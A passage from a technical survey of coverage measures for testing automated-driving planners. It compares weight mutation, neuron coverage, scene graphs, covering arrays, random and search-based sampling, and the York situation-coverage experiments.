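The problem gets harder with more comparisons. Seven mutants and ten scenarios give each weight 70 comparisons, and one apparent difference is enough to cover it. If each comparison has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, an irrelevant weight has a 97% chance of counting as covered. To reduce that to about 5%, the tester would have to accept only differences that had less than a 0.07% chance (5%/70) of arising by luck. Complete separation meets that threshold with seven runs of each version. An experiment of the size used in 2019 would then need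 3,010 simulations instead of 430, which at three minutes each would take about 150 hours instead of 21.5.

Laurent and colleagues report that suitable heuristics keep the computation of coverage manageable, and that the criterion distinguishes between scenarios. For cost weights, using only the multipliers 0 and 10 would reduce the total to 780 simulations, or 39 hours. Each weight would need 20 comparisons, and six runs of each version would be enough. However, the argument for using only the extremes is no longer exact when the simulator is noisy.

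Testers should also compare how often each version takes each action, because an average may not show which action the planner chose. Near a switching point, small perception errors might make the original planner overtake in 6 of 10 runs and the mutant in 9 of 10. If the parameter had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 30% of the time, so ten runs of each version are not enough to tell whether the parameter matters.

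Arcaini and colleagues suggest reducing noise by replacing each result with a weighted mean of the results from the most similar scenarios. They find that this gives a more representative value without rerunning any simulations. A grant report in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, presents the method as a response to noisy simulators such as Autonomoose. The method is less suitable near a decision threshold. If the planner brakes hard at a gap of 24 m but not at 26 m, averaging the two results blurs the change the tester is looking for.

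### Uncovered weights and weights that act together

If no test covers a weight, the suite may lack the right scenario, or the weight may never matter. For example, if the toy planner generated only candidates within the speed limit, no traffic situation could make `w_limit` relevant. Laurent and colleagues would mark such a weight as an infeasible requirement and report a possible problem in the planner. No general procedure can detect every such weight, because the problem is undecidable. Apollo's creeping stage raised a similar difficulty, but there the tester could read the condition that blocked it.

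Some weights change the planner's decision only when they are changed together. Suppose staying in the lane costs 6, while swerving costs 3 plus two weighted penalties of 4 and 5, for a total of 12. Removing the first penalty lowers the cost of swerving to 8, and removing the second lowers it to 7, so the planner stays in its lane in both cases. Raising either penalty doesn't change the decision either, because it increases the cost of swerving. Neither weight therefore counts as covered, even though the planner would swerve if both penalties were removed. This could happen in the industrial planner, which has two weights for sideways acceleration.

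Weight coverage changes one weight at a time, so Tang and colleagues overstate it when they describe it as covering the possible configurations of the planner. Changing every pair of the six weights, with seven multipliers each, would take another 735 mutants. A covering array with eight values per weight (the original and seven changes) needs only 64 configurations to include every pair of values for any two weights. But most of those configurations change all or nearly all of the weights at once, so if the path changes, the tester still has to find out which weights caused it.

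### Fault detection and use since 2024

It was not known in 2019 whether suites with higher weight coverage find more faults, and Laurent and colleagues left the question to future work. The results reported for Autonomoose concern the differences between scenarios and the resources the method requires, not fault detection. A suite can cover a weight and miss a fault in the same term of the formula. For example, if a programmer forgot to take the absolute value of sideways acceleration, the formula would reward acceleration to the left. Scenarios with only right turns would cover `w_side` without revealing the mistake. To measure how coverage relates to fault detection, researchers would have to plant many such faults and compare suites of equal size but different coverage.

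Tang and colleagues raise a related concern that most measures for planners are specific to one system and may not suit others. The work on Autonomoose partly addresses this by extending the idea to a second system and to rules as well as costs.

Later work has mostly used other measures. In *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2024) train a reinforcement-learning agent to change weather and traffic during a drive until the ego vehicle crashes. The agent observes errors in localisation and perception but not the planner's internal state, which the researchers left out because it is hard to evaluate a trajectory that the car has not yet driven. Their tool produced 30% to 115% more collisions than an earlier one, but this does not measure how many of the planner's parameters the tests covered. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a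 multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) discusses coverage of scenarios, situations and requirements, all of which a tester can measure without changing the planner.

Thomas Laurent, first author of the 2019 and 2023 studies, has since worked on related problems. The publications on his Trinity College Dublin page include a search for good configurations of an autonomous delivery system (2025) and search-based testing of a scheduler for delivery robots (2026). Two others, from 2025 and 2026, evaluate ways to select mutants by static analysis, before running any of them. If such a selection worked for planner parameters, it would reduce the most computationally demanding part of the method, which is rerunning every scenario for every mutant.

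## Planners whose decisions are learned

A cost-based planner at least has a formula whose weights a tester can change one at a time. When a neural network computes the trajectory, the formula can have billions of weights, and no single one stands for delay, comfort or the speed limit. In outline, the program looks like this:

```
x = camera_image
for each layer in network:
    x = max(0, layer.weights * x + layer.offsets)
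trajectory = output_weights * x
```

The same lines of code run whether the vehicle overtakes or waits. The only decision in the code is whether another layer remains, and processing a single image produces both outcomes of that check, so one test gives 100% decision coverage. The `max` function makes a comparison for every neuron, the unit that computes one number in a layer, but none of these comparisons corresponds to a driving choice. A network with 1,000 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of zero and positive outputs, and the vehicle may overtake under a vast number of them. NIST doubts that testers can apply MC/DC, branch coverage or statement coverage to neural networks because a network's behaviour depends on connections formed from large volumes of data, not on coded logic.

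*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "end-to-end" for any system that learns its parts together for the final driving task. Many such systems still produce maps of occupied space or lists of detected objects along the way. A tester can use these to find out what the system detected, but not why it overtook. The final outputs range from steering commands to trajectories and discrete action tokens. Tokens are easy to count, but like the other outputs, they record only what the system chose, not why it chose it.

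### Rules around a learned core

Tesla went furthest in removing coded decisions. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rule-based C++ with a single neural network that turns camera images into driving controls. A human must still supervise the software in private cars, so it is not strictly an automated driving system there. Tesla also used the end-to-end design in the robotaxi pilot it began in Austin in June 2025, with a safety driver in the passenger seat.

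Other companies keep a separate check. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move to fewer, larger models, along with an independent onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. That layer is partly learned, so it too may lack a readable branch for each rule. NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end stack with a safety-certified perception and planning stack, and the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses NVIDIA's learned stack for core driving beside a classical safety stack. According to 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry summit in Japan, an arbitration layer evaluates the trajectories from both stacks in real time and selects one. One PwC consultant at the same event called combinations of rules and learned driving the mainstream of development,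 a view that fits what Waymo and NVIDIA publish.

Research systems have similar checks. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), a guard checks the network's command against explicit traffic rules and replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists Interfuser among the learned planners with handwritten rules around them. Interfuser drove the ego vehicle in the motorway tests by Goyal and colleagues, so a tester could have measured branch coverage in those tests, but only for the handwritten rules.

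Ordinary drives rarely trigger such rules. If a network outputs an unsafe trajectory in one drive out of 1,000, a suite of 24 tests has about a 2% chance of triggering the guard. Testers can cover all the guard's branches in an afternoon by feeding it unsafe trajectories directly, but this covers none of the choices the network makes when the guard stays inactive. Testers have tried several substitutes for branch coverage for those choices.

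### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. A test activates a neuron if it makes the neuron's output exceed a threshold the tester sets.

In about 2021, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues connected this measure to combination testing in *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They used two networks, Rambo and Chauffeur, which predict a steering angle from a camera image. They treated each suitable transformation of a seed image, such as a change in brightness, as a parameter, built a pairwise array, and applied each row's transformations to the image. They compared the results with those of DeepTest, an earlier tool that also tests steering networks with transformed images.

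A single seed image activated between 6% and 22% of the 1,427 neurons they counted in Chauffeur. Adding the pairwise images more than doubled the number in 16 of 19 groups of images. For the comparison with DeepTest, they cut the pairwise sets at random to the size of DeepTest's sets:

| Network | Groups in which pairwise images activated more neurons |
|---|---|
| Rambo | 18 of 19 |
| Chauffeur | 19 of 19, three of them only marginally |

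These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, since both networks only steer and are tiny by current standards. According to the 2026 summit report, NVIDIA's in-vehicle model has about two billion weights. The result is better evidence for mixing several transformations in one image than for covering all pairs, because a pairwise set that has lost a random part of its rows usually no longer contains every pair. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left a comparison with random combinations to future work. They also compared their images only with those from DeepTest's simpler method, leaving out its search for higher neuron coverage because that search can produce images that could never occur in reality.

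A neuron can count as covered even when the vehicle does not take the action it represents. Suppose a network's last layer has one neuron for overtaking and one for staying behind, and the vehicle takes the action with the higher output. If a test gives 0.6 for overtaking and 0.8 for staying behind, and the activation threshold is 0.5, both neurons count as covered although the vehicle stayed behind. NIST considers it far from clear that neuron coverage has much to do with correctness or safety, and compares it to statement coverage in ordinary software.

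### Covering the inputs instead

If nothing inside the planner is useful to count, testers can count the combinations of scenario parameters that their tests cover. This requires only the parameter table and the list of tests, not access to the network. NIST argues that because structural measures do not apply to many learned components, input space coverage "may be the only way" to judge whether the tests are adequate. For high assurance, it recommends testing all five-way to seven-way combinations or measuring which ones the existing tests miss.

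That recommendation is based on failures in conventional software, each triggered by six or fewer factors. Nobody has shown that the same limit holds for a network that takes millions of pixels as input. The recommendation also requires many simulations. If each parameter has four values, a strength-5 array needs at least 1,024 tests and a strength-7 array at least 16,384, which would take at least 34 days at three minutes per simulation.

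The link between input coverage and decisions is also weaker for learned planners. From the toy planner's code, a tester can work out how many settings force overtaking, and so how many the tests must contain to guarantee it. For a network, the tester could find out how many settings force a manoeuvre only by running every combination, which would make the guarantee unnecessary. The network's code also has no 25 m threshold to show where to divide short gaps from long ones.

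Input coverage remains valid when developers retrain the network, because the table describes traffic, not the planner. It is a good measure of how varied the tests were, but it does not measure how well they covered the planner's decisions.

### Counting what the traffic does

*Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* counts the behaviours of the test pedestrians, not those of the vehicle. Up to five pedestrians stand beside a straight two-lane road, 99 m long, while an automated vehicle drives past. They follow one of six strategies, ranging from random movement to reinforcement learning, in which a pedestrian learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The study logs the situations that arise and the different actions the pedestrians take.

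Random pedestrians had by far the highest action coverage. They were also the worst at producing interesting tests, meaning tests in which a pedestrian enters the vehicle's path while the vehicle can still avoid a collision:

| Strategy | Interesting tests with one pedestrian | With five pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8% | 22.8% |
| Crosses when the vehicle is near | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 40.2% |

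A pedestrian who wanders on the pavement adds many actions to the count without giving the vehicle anything to decide. Good tests also score lower, because the simulation stops as soon as a test becomes interesting, which leaves less time for new situations to arise. The study did not record whether the vehicle passed. To measure decision coverage, the tester would have to apply the same kind of count to the ego vehicle.

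### Scene graphs

*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) counts arrangements of traffic without fixing the number of vehicles in advance. Each road user is a node, and an edge records whether one user leads, follows, drives beside or approaches another. The framework omits edges that other edges imply. For example, if three cars drive in a row, it links the first to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third.

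They then defined 18 archetypes by hand, such as a car ahead with another car in the next lane, and searched for these patterns in the graphs of 17,000 scenes recorded in six US cities (the Argoverse 2.0 dataset) and 2,050 scenes generated in the CARLA simulator. Overall node coverage was 62%, which suggests that more than a third of the road users belonged to no archetype. A cut-out at an intersection, in which the car ahead leaves the lane, appeared in 8.2% of the recorded scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones, or about six scenes. This difference matters to anyone relying on a simulator's random traffic. Some of their other figures are harder to interpret. For example, they report that following and overtaking occur together in 15.2% of recorded scenes and 1.8% of simulated ones, but overtaking is not among the 18 archetypes.

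Two scenes with the same graph can still require different decisions. On a wet road, the toy planner brakes hard at 20 m but not at 30 m. Both scenes show one car behind another, and the graph contains no information about the road surface.

A second method in the same paper replaces handmade patterns with a neural network that turns each graph into a list of 192 numbers. Scenes with similar numbers count as similar, so a tester can look for recorded scenes that have no similar simulated scene. Mühlenstädt and Bause made two slightly altered copies of each graph, adding noise to the speeds and distances and dropping some edges, and trained the network to give both copies similar numbers. This training suits dataset comparison but is a drawback for finding decision boundaries, because it makes the network insensitive to small changes in distance, such as the change from 26 m to 24 m that makes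 the toy planner brake.

### Cheaper labels for recorded drives

Coverage of recorded drives first requires somebody to label what happened in them. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, count which of 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path, occur in a collection of 90,000 short scenes from a fleet of automated vehicles. The labels came in stages:

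1. A mostly automated tool labelled 10,000 scenes. Yildiz and colleagues treat these labels as equivalent to human ones.
2. They trained a large vision-language model on 8,000 of those scenes, and it labelled the other 80,000 from a few key frames each.
3. They trained SCOUT, a much smaller network, to reproduce the large model's labels from data that the vehicle's perception software had already computed.

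| | Large model | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| Reported conflicts that were real (precision) | 86% | 82% |
| Real conflicts found (recall) | 82% | 79% |
| Combined score (F1) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Time per scene | 69.4 s | 7.3 s |

At these speeds, one graphics card would need 72 days to label all 90,000 scenes with the large model and less than eight with SCOUT. The loss of accuracy is small, but accuracy was measured as agreement with the mostly automated tool, so how well either model matches careful human labels is unknown.

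Errors affect coverage more than the averages suggest. If a type of conflict never occurs in the collection, but SCOUT wrongly reports it once in every 10,000 scenes, the coverage report will show nine false examples. A person should therefore check the scenes for any type that SCOUT rarely reports. SCOUT also depends on the vehicle's own perception data, so it may miss a motorcycle that the vehicle missed. Like the scene graphs, it describes the situation the planner faced, not the planner's choice.

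### Probing a boundary from outside

A test can reveal a decision boundary without access to the code by finding two nearly identical scenes that lead to different paths. *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie et al., 2024) searches for such pairs. It starts with a scene in which a person has confirmed that the vehicle takes the best path, then adds, removes or changes other vehicles and traffic cones. The changes must stay clear of the space the vehicle needs at each moment, so the original path should remain the best.

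To compare the two drives, Decictor divides the map into cells 2 m wide and lists the cells that each path touches, *C*₁ and *C*₂. It treats the decision as unchanged if

|*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂| / |*C*₁ ∪ *C*₂| > 0.6,

that is, if the cells that both paths share make up more than 60% of all the cells that either path touches. Suppose each path touches 50 cells. If the second path uses the next lane for 20 of them, the paths share 30 of 70 cells, or 43%, and Decictor reports a changed decision. If it uses the next lane for only 10, they share 40 of 60, or 67%, and the short detour counts as the same path. When no change appears, a search keeps the scenes whose paths, speeds and headings differ most from the original and alters them further.

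Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 in six situations and repeated each four-hour run ten times. Decictor found 63.9 changed decisions on average across the six, compared with 35.4 when it chose scenes at random but made the same careful changes. The researchers then examined the cases and unanimously judged 38.7 of the 63.9 to be worse than the original path. In one case, two obstacles near a junction exit made Apollo treat a 3.5 m lane as impassable, although its vehicle was 2.1 m wide and the original path was still free.

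Apollo's planner is not learned, and the simulator gave it perfect perception data, so the results do not show how well the method works on a neural network. But Decictor uses only the driven path, so its comparison does not depend on how the planner is built. A tester could also locate the boundary where the planner's decision changes. If the vehicle keeps its path with a cone 40 cm from the lane marking and changes it with the cone on the marking, five more runs, each halving the interval, would locate the switch to within about 1 cm, provided that identical runs give identical results and there is only one switch.

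The grid does not record speed, which is a serious limitation for the toy planner. Whether the vehicle follows the car ahead, brakes hard or waits behind it, it stays in its lane and touches the same cells if it drives the same stretch of road. Only overtaking would register as a different decision. To tell the other three apart, a tester also needs to compare speed and braking.

### The toy planner as a black box

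Suppose a tester can observe how the toy planner drives but cannot see its code, and sorts the manoeuvres into classes. The tester finds four: the vehicle keeps its speed behind the other car, brakes hard, slows down and stays behind, or overtakes. The planner has five branches, because one makes it slow down and stay behind when a junction is near and another does the same when the left lane is occupied. Tests that show all four manoeuvres can therefore miss one of these two branches.

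Pairs of tests that differ in one parameter recover the missing reason:

| Test | Situation | Observed manoeuvre | Branch in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slow car, short gap, lane free, junction far, road wet | brakes hard | brake hard |
| 2 | as test 1, but road dry | overtakes | overtake |
| 3 | as test 1, but long gap | overtakes | overtake |
| 4 | as test 3, but lane occupied | stays behind | wait for the lane |
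| 5 | as test 3, but junction near | stays behind | wait behind |
| 6 | as test 3, but car ahead at ego speed | keeps its speed | follow |

Tests 1, 2, 4 and 6 produce every manoeuvre but miss the branch for a nearby junction. Together, the six tests take all five branches and show that each of the five parameters can change the manoeuvre on its own. This is the same idea as MC/DC, applied to the driving instead of the code, and it needs the same minimum of *n* + 1 tests. A tester could find the pairs by running a covering array and then changing one value at a time. The classes are easy to explain and apply equally to coded and learned planners, since overtaking is untested in either kind if the vehicle never overtakes in a test.

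The objection is that the tester has no independent list of what is missing. If the planner had a sixth branch for waiting behind a stopped car on a wet road, the six tests would never trigger it, because none of them includes a stopped car. Yet every manoeuvre and every parameter would appear covered. A coverage report from the code would list the branch as not taken, as Apollo's report did for the creeping stage.

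A learned planner makes this worse, because a manoeuvre may not come from a single rule. In the toy planner, every overtaking manoeuvre passes the same check for a free lane, so a correct result in one test is some evidence about the others. A network might overtake at gaps of 30 and 34 m but not at 32 m, or react to the colour of the car ahead. The tester can still use manoeuvre classes to list the planner's actions and, with paired tests, find some of the reasons for them. But one test per class is much weaker evidence than one test per branch, so each class needs many tests with different exact values and surroundings. Changing one condition in coded logic leaves the other conditions unchanged, but retraining a network can move every boundary at once, so the tester has to repeat all the pairs for each new version.

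## Systematic combinations compared with scenario sampling

Testers have to repeat their tests for every new version of a planner, and they can rarely simulate everything they would like to. A covering array is one way to spend a limited number of simulations. The alternative is scenario sampling, in which the tester draws scenarios at random, draws them according to how often they occur in real traffic, or has a program search for failures. These methods support different claims:

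| Method | What the tester can claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Covering array of strength *t* | The tests include every valid combination of any *t* parameters in the model | How often the system would fail on the road |
| Sampling by real-world frequency | The failure rate lies within a stated margin | How the system handles situations too rare to appear in the sample |
| Search for failures | These scenarios make the system fail | Whether the system is safe if the search finds nothing |

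### The chance that random tests hit a combination

If a random test contains a given combination with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* independent tests contains it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The toy planner overtakes in 6 of its 48 combinations, so *p* is 1/8 and six random tests have a 55% chance of reaching overtaking at least once. The same formula gives the average share of value pairs that six random tests cover. A given pair appears in a random test with probability 1/6 if it includes a value for the car ahead, and 1/4 otherwise. On average, six tests therefore cover 67% of the first kind and 82% of the second, or 74% of all 48 pairs.

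The six-row array from the earlier sections contains every pair but never makes the planner overtake, which seems to favour random tests. However, that array is only one of many. The tester can assign the value labels in 96 ways (six for the car ahead, times two for each of the other four parameters), and every assignment gives a valid pairwise array. If the tester picks one of the 96 at random, the comparison looks like this:

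| Result | Six random tests | Six-row pairwise array |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of values covered, on average | 74% | 100% |
| Chance of overtaking at least once | 55% | 67% |
| Chance of taking all five branches | 8% | 33% |

A strength-2 array guarantees coverage of only one of the five branches (following). It still does better than scenario sampling because its rows differ more from one another and are less likely to take the same branch twice.

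The difference shrinks with more tests. The smallest strength-4 array has 24 tests and always covers all five branches, while 24 random tests have a 91% chance of covering them all. Random testing is inefficient mainly at covering the last few combinations. A 95% chance of covering all 48 pairs requires about 35 random tests.

These figures assume that all 48 combinations are equally likely, but a tester may instead draw scenarios by real-world frequency. If a slower car, a short gap and a wet road occur together in one encounter out of 10,000, the tester then needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of including that combination at least once. An array of strength 3 needs only one row to cover it. NIST recommends combination testing for autonomous systems largely because traditional tests would very probably miss such rare combinations.

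### From a sample to a failure rate

An advantage of frequency-based sampling over covering arrays is that its results describe real traffic. If 40 of 1,000 sampled drives end in a failure, the estimated failure rate is 4%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. If none of *N* drives fails, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*N*.

The tester cannot calculate a real-world failure rate from the share of covering-array rows that fail. If one row in six ends in a collision, that does not mean the system would crash in 17% of real encounters, because the tester chose the rows to cover combinations, not to represent traffic. The share of failures in a search is an even poorer guide to the real-world rate, because the search is designed to move towards failures.

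Frequency-based sampling is difficult because it requires so many drives. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) puts the reliability that driving systems need at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. By the 3/*N* rule, showing this would take 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, of driving without a failure. The paper also cites an estimate that demonstrating safety statistically would require more than 11 billion miles. Two of the paper's four researchers also worked on ComOpT.

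Importance sampling reduces the number of drives needed by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur, then multiplying each result by the ratio of the situation's real frequency to its test frequency. Suppose the hard-braking situation occurs in one encounter out of 10,000, but the tester uses it in 500 of 1,000 simulations, and ten of the 500 fail. The failure rate within the situation is 2%, so it contributes 2% × 1/10,000, or two failures per million encounters, to the overall rate. Ordinary sampling would take 500,000 encounters on average to produce one such failure. The two-per-million estimate covers only hard braking. If the other 500 simulations represent ordinary traffic and none fails, the tester can conclude only that the failure rate there is probably below 0.6%, which is far too loose a bound to establish an overall rate of two per million.

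Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if one encounter in 100 produces a short gap, one short gap in 100 becomes a near miss, and one near miss in 100 becomes a collision, the collision rate is one in a million. The tester can estimate the probability of each step with a few thousand simulations if they start from realistic examples of the previous event.

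### An experiment with emergency braking

Klück and colleagues compared covering arrays, random testing and search-based testing on two prototypes of an automatic emergency braking system. Neither prototype is an automated driving system, because emergency braking assists a human driver. However, they used the same parameter model, constraints and simulator for all three methods, which is unusual.

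A commercial tool based on IPOG produced one pairwise suite of 978 tests and one three-way suite of 21,418. For random testing, the researchers generated ten sets of 978 tests by drawing a value for each parameter and discarding tests that violated a constraint. For the search, they produced ten sets of about 900 to 1,020 tests for each system with a genetic algorithm:

1. Generate 40 random scenarios and run them. Score each by its lowest time to collision, which is the time until two objects would meet if they kept their course and speed.
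2. Pick three scenarios at random and keep the most dangerous one. Repeat this to fill the next generation.
3. Let pairs of scenarios exchange road users, so that one might receive the other's pedestrian, and replace some values with random ones from the model.
4. Stop after five generations. Six such searches together make up one set.

The search found by far the most crashes:

| Tests | Crashes, first system | Crashes, second system |
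|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 36 (3.7% of tests) | 77 (7.9%) |
| Three-way | 1,851 (8.6%) | 1,898 (8.9%) |
| Random, average of ten sets | 39 (4.0%) | 34 (3.5%) |
| Search, average of ten sets | 198 (19.9%) | 397 (42.1%) |

On the first system, the search produced about five times as many crashes as the random or pairwise tests. It was also the least predictable method, with one set producing 109 crashes on the second system and another producing 661.

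Klück and colleagues also distinguished five types of crash, in which the ego vehicle hit either the vehicle ahead or one of two pedestrians. For pedestrians, "front" and "side" refer to the side of the box around the pedestrian that the ego vehicle struck. In the next table, the number before each slash is for the first system and the number after it is for the second.

| Crash type | Crashes in pairwise tests | Crashes in three-way tests | Random sets that found it | Search sets that found it |
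|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | 0 / 57 | 2 / 1,356 | 1 / 10 | 2 / 10 |
| Pedestrian 1, front | 12 / 3 | 604 / 122 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Pedestrian 1, side | 18 / 12 | 999 / 96 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Pedestrian 2, front | 4 / 1 | 159 / 286 | 5 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Pedestrian 2, side | 2 / 4 | 87 / 38 | 2 / 1 | 8 / 4 |

The pairwise tests missed one type on the first system and none on the second. Three-way testing found all five types on both systems but used more than twenty times as many tests. The search often missed crashes with the second pedestrian. Klück and colleagues explain that the first pedestrian enters from the right, sometimes from behind parked cars, while the second crosses the oncoming lane first and is visible for longer. Once the search finds easy crashes with the first pedestrian, it keeps producing similar ones.

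The missed crash type is weak evidence against pairwise testing. On the first system, 1 of 9,780 random tests and 2 of 21,418 three-way tests ended in a crash with the vehicle ahead, or about one test in 10,000. At that rate, 978 random tests have a 9% chance of finding one, and 21,418 have an 88% chance. The three-way suite may therefore have succeeded mostly because it was large. Klück and colleagues did not run an equally large random set, which would have separated the effect of size from the effect of covering triples. One of the ten search sets found all five crash types on the first system with 1,005 tests.

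On the second system, size does not explain the difference. The three-way tests produced 286 crashes into the front of the second pedestrian's box. At the same rate, the 9,780 random tests would have produced about 130, but they produced none. The two methods must have generated very different mixtures of scenes. One possible cause is that discarding invalid random tests changed how often particular numbers of pedestrians and vehicles appeared. Klück and colleagues attribute the difference to the arrays' even coverage of the input space, which they measured as follows:

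| Tests | Pairs | Triples | Four-way | Five-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 100% | 42% | 13% | 4% |
| Random | 79.9% | 34.1% | 10.8% | 3% |
| Search, first system | 75.7% | 30.2% | 8.9% | 2% |
| Search, second system | 74.5% | 29.2% | 8.8% | 2% |

The search has the lowest coverage because new scenarios inherit most of their values from earlier ones. It also has the most crashes, so coverage does not predict the number of crashes when the methods differ this much. Coverage matches the variety of crashes better, at least on the second system. The coverage percentages are comparable within this study, but possibly not with figures from elsewhere. *Coverage Metrics for T-Wise Feature Interactions* notes that researchers do not agree on how to calculate *t*-way coverage, including which combinations to count.

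The experiment measured input coverage and crash types, not branch coverage. Two types of crash can come from the same faulty line of code, and a branch can run without causing a crash. The researchers also used only one array of each strength, although another pairwise array might have found the missing crash type or missed a different one. The search was at a disadvantage because it could only choose values from the shared model, whereas a search normally benefits from adjusting speeds and distances in small steps.

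Klück and colleagues cite a much larger comparison on ordinary software, by Wu and others. In that comparison, combination testing detected failures at a higher rate than random testing in 98% of 1,683 test scenarios for which the researchers knew the constraints.

### The York studies of situation coverage

Researchers at the University of York got less encouraging results with a related measure called situation coverage, the share of possible situations, as the tester defines them, that a set of tests includes. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, tried it on a simple simulated car that had to find a target in a small road network without hitting other cars or leaving its lane. They planted seven faults in the car's software, one of which halved the distance at which it could detect road markings.

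Each map was described by three distances, such as the distance from the car's start to the target. Dividing each distance into six levels gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 situations. One generator created 20,000 random maps and simulated only those that matched a situation not yet covered. For comparison, a second generator had the same computing time and simulated every map it created.

| Result | Guided by coverage | Random |
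|---|---|---|
| Maps simulated, on average | about 170 | 218 |
| Situations covered | about 80% | 36% |
| Planted faults revealed per map | 5.05 of 7 | 4.50 of 7 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | 27% | 20% |

One method achieved more than twice the coverage of the other but performed only slightly better, and both found all seven faults. In a separate series of runs, situation coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often the tests revealed a fault.

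It was hard for any method to outperform the others in this experiment. About a third of the runs ended in an accident even without a planted fault, so Hawkins and Alexander had to use faults that were easy to trigger, and random tests found those easily too. Three distances are also a very crude description of a traffic situation.

Two of the seven faults affected the car only while it was overtaking. The coverage-guided tests revealed these two faults 16 percentage points more often than random tests did, compared with 3 to 6 points for the other five. Hawkins and Alexander explain that the car is more likely to overtake on a long route, and the coverage measure required some long routes. Systematic variation therefore helped most where a fault was in a branch that random tests seldom reached.

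Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, repeated a later York experiment by Tahir and Alexander in the CARLA simulator. The ego vehicle approached a T-junction and used a camera and a neural network to detect another vehicle and brake for it. The test generator varied the weather and the traffic, favoring the values it had used least.

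In the earlier experiment, random tests produced more failures than coverage-guided ones. Proma and Alexander suspected that the faults in that experiment were too easy to find, so they made them subtler. For example, the vehicle normally accepts a detection if the network is at least 70% confident. Tahir and Alexander had raised this threshold to 95%, but Proma and Alexander raised it to only 80%. They expected situation coverage to do better with the subtler faults, but it again gave no advantage over random generation.

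This does not settle the question for covering arrays. The generator balanced how often it used each individual value, which is closer to coverage of strength 1 than to covering pairs. Proma and Alexander also compared the number of failures, which a method can increase by repeating one dangerous situation many times. Chance seems to have had a large effect on the results too. The coverage-guided tests produced fewer failures with one of the planted faults, which made the vehicle react only to objects within 1.5 m, than with no planted fault.

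### Mutation scores for interaction sampling

A mutation score is the share of planted faults, or mutants, that the tests detect. It avoids the problem of repeated failures because it counts each fault once. *Feature-Interaction Sampling for Scenario-based Testing of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) used it to judge interaction sampling, which, like a covering array, selects scenarios that cover all *t*-way combinations. On two emergency-braking systems, interaction sampling greatly reduced the number of scenarios without lowering the mutation score. Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, put the reduction at up to 96%.

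The researchers also compared interaction sampling with random sampling on an adaptive cruise control with 62 mutants. The model allowed about 152 trillion scenarios, from which they used each method to select ten sets of 7 and ten sets of 80. The median mutation scores were similar, but the random sets' scores varied more. A tester who runs only one set therefore has good reason to prefer interaction sampling, since an unlucky random set could miss many more faults than usual.

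The hit-probability formula helps explain why the medians were so close. Birkemeyer and Schaefer divided each continuous parameter into three classes, so a random test contains a given pair of classes with a probability of about 1/9. A set of 80 random tests has a 99.99% chance of covering that pair. Where most parameters have few values, random tests cover nearly all the pairs, so an array can add little. Its advantage is greater for parameters with many values, for higher strengths, and for very small sets. Seven random tests, for example, have only a 56% chance of covering the same pair.

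### When a result can mislead

A failure count can mislead the tester if the ego vehicle could not have avoided the failures. Li and colleagues collected several examples from published tools. Other vehicles were responsible for 151 of 192 accidents generated by the search tool AV-Fuzzer, according to a manual analysis. In another study, which started the other vehicles from random positions and had them drive at constant speeds, other vehicles caused all 1,109 accidents. Repetition also inflates the counts. DoppelTest, which EVITA competed with in the Apollo tests described earlier, produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct. The others differed only in objects that should not have affected the ego vehicle.

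A test can also be too easy. Li and colleagues describe an ego vehicle merging into a main road while another car approaches the same point. If both drive at the same speed and can collide only within 5 m of the merge point, a collision requires their starting distances from that point to differ by 10 m or less. If the tester draws both distances at random between 0 and 100 m, they differ by more than 10 m in 81% of tests. A planner that ignored the other car would pass all of those tests. Li and colleagues therefore recommend tests that the vehicle can pass only by changing its speed.

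Li and colleagues' main objection is that many methods assume a system that handles a difficult situation will also handle an easier one. They call this rationality. They tested eight open driving systems, including Apollo, Autoware and Interfuser, at merges, lane changes and intersections. Five of the eight violated the assumption. Apollo failed in 3.9% of the lane-change tests although it had passed more difficult ones. At merges, it waited unnecessarily in 12.7% of the tests.

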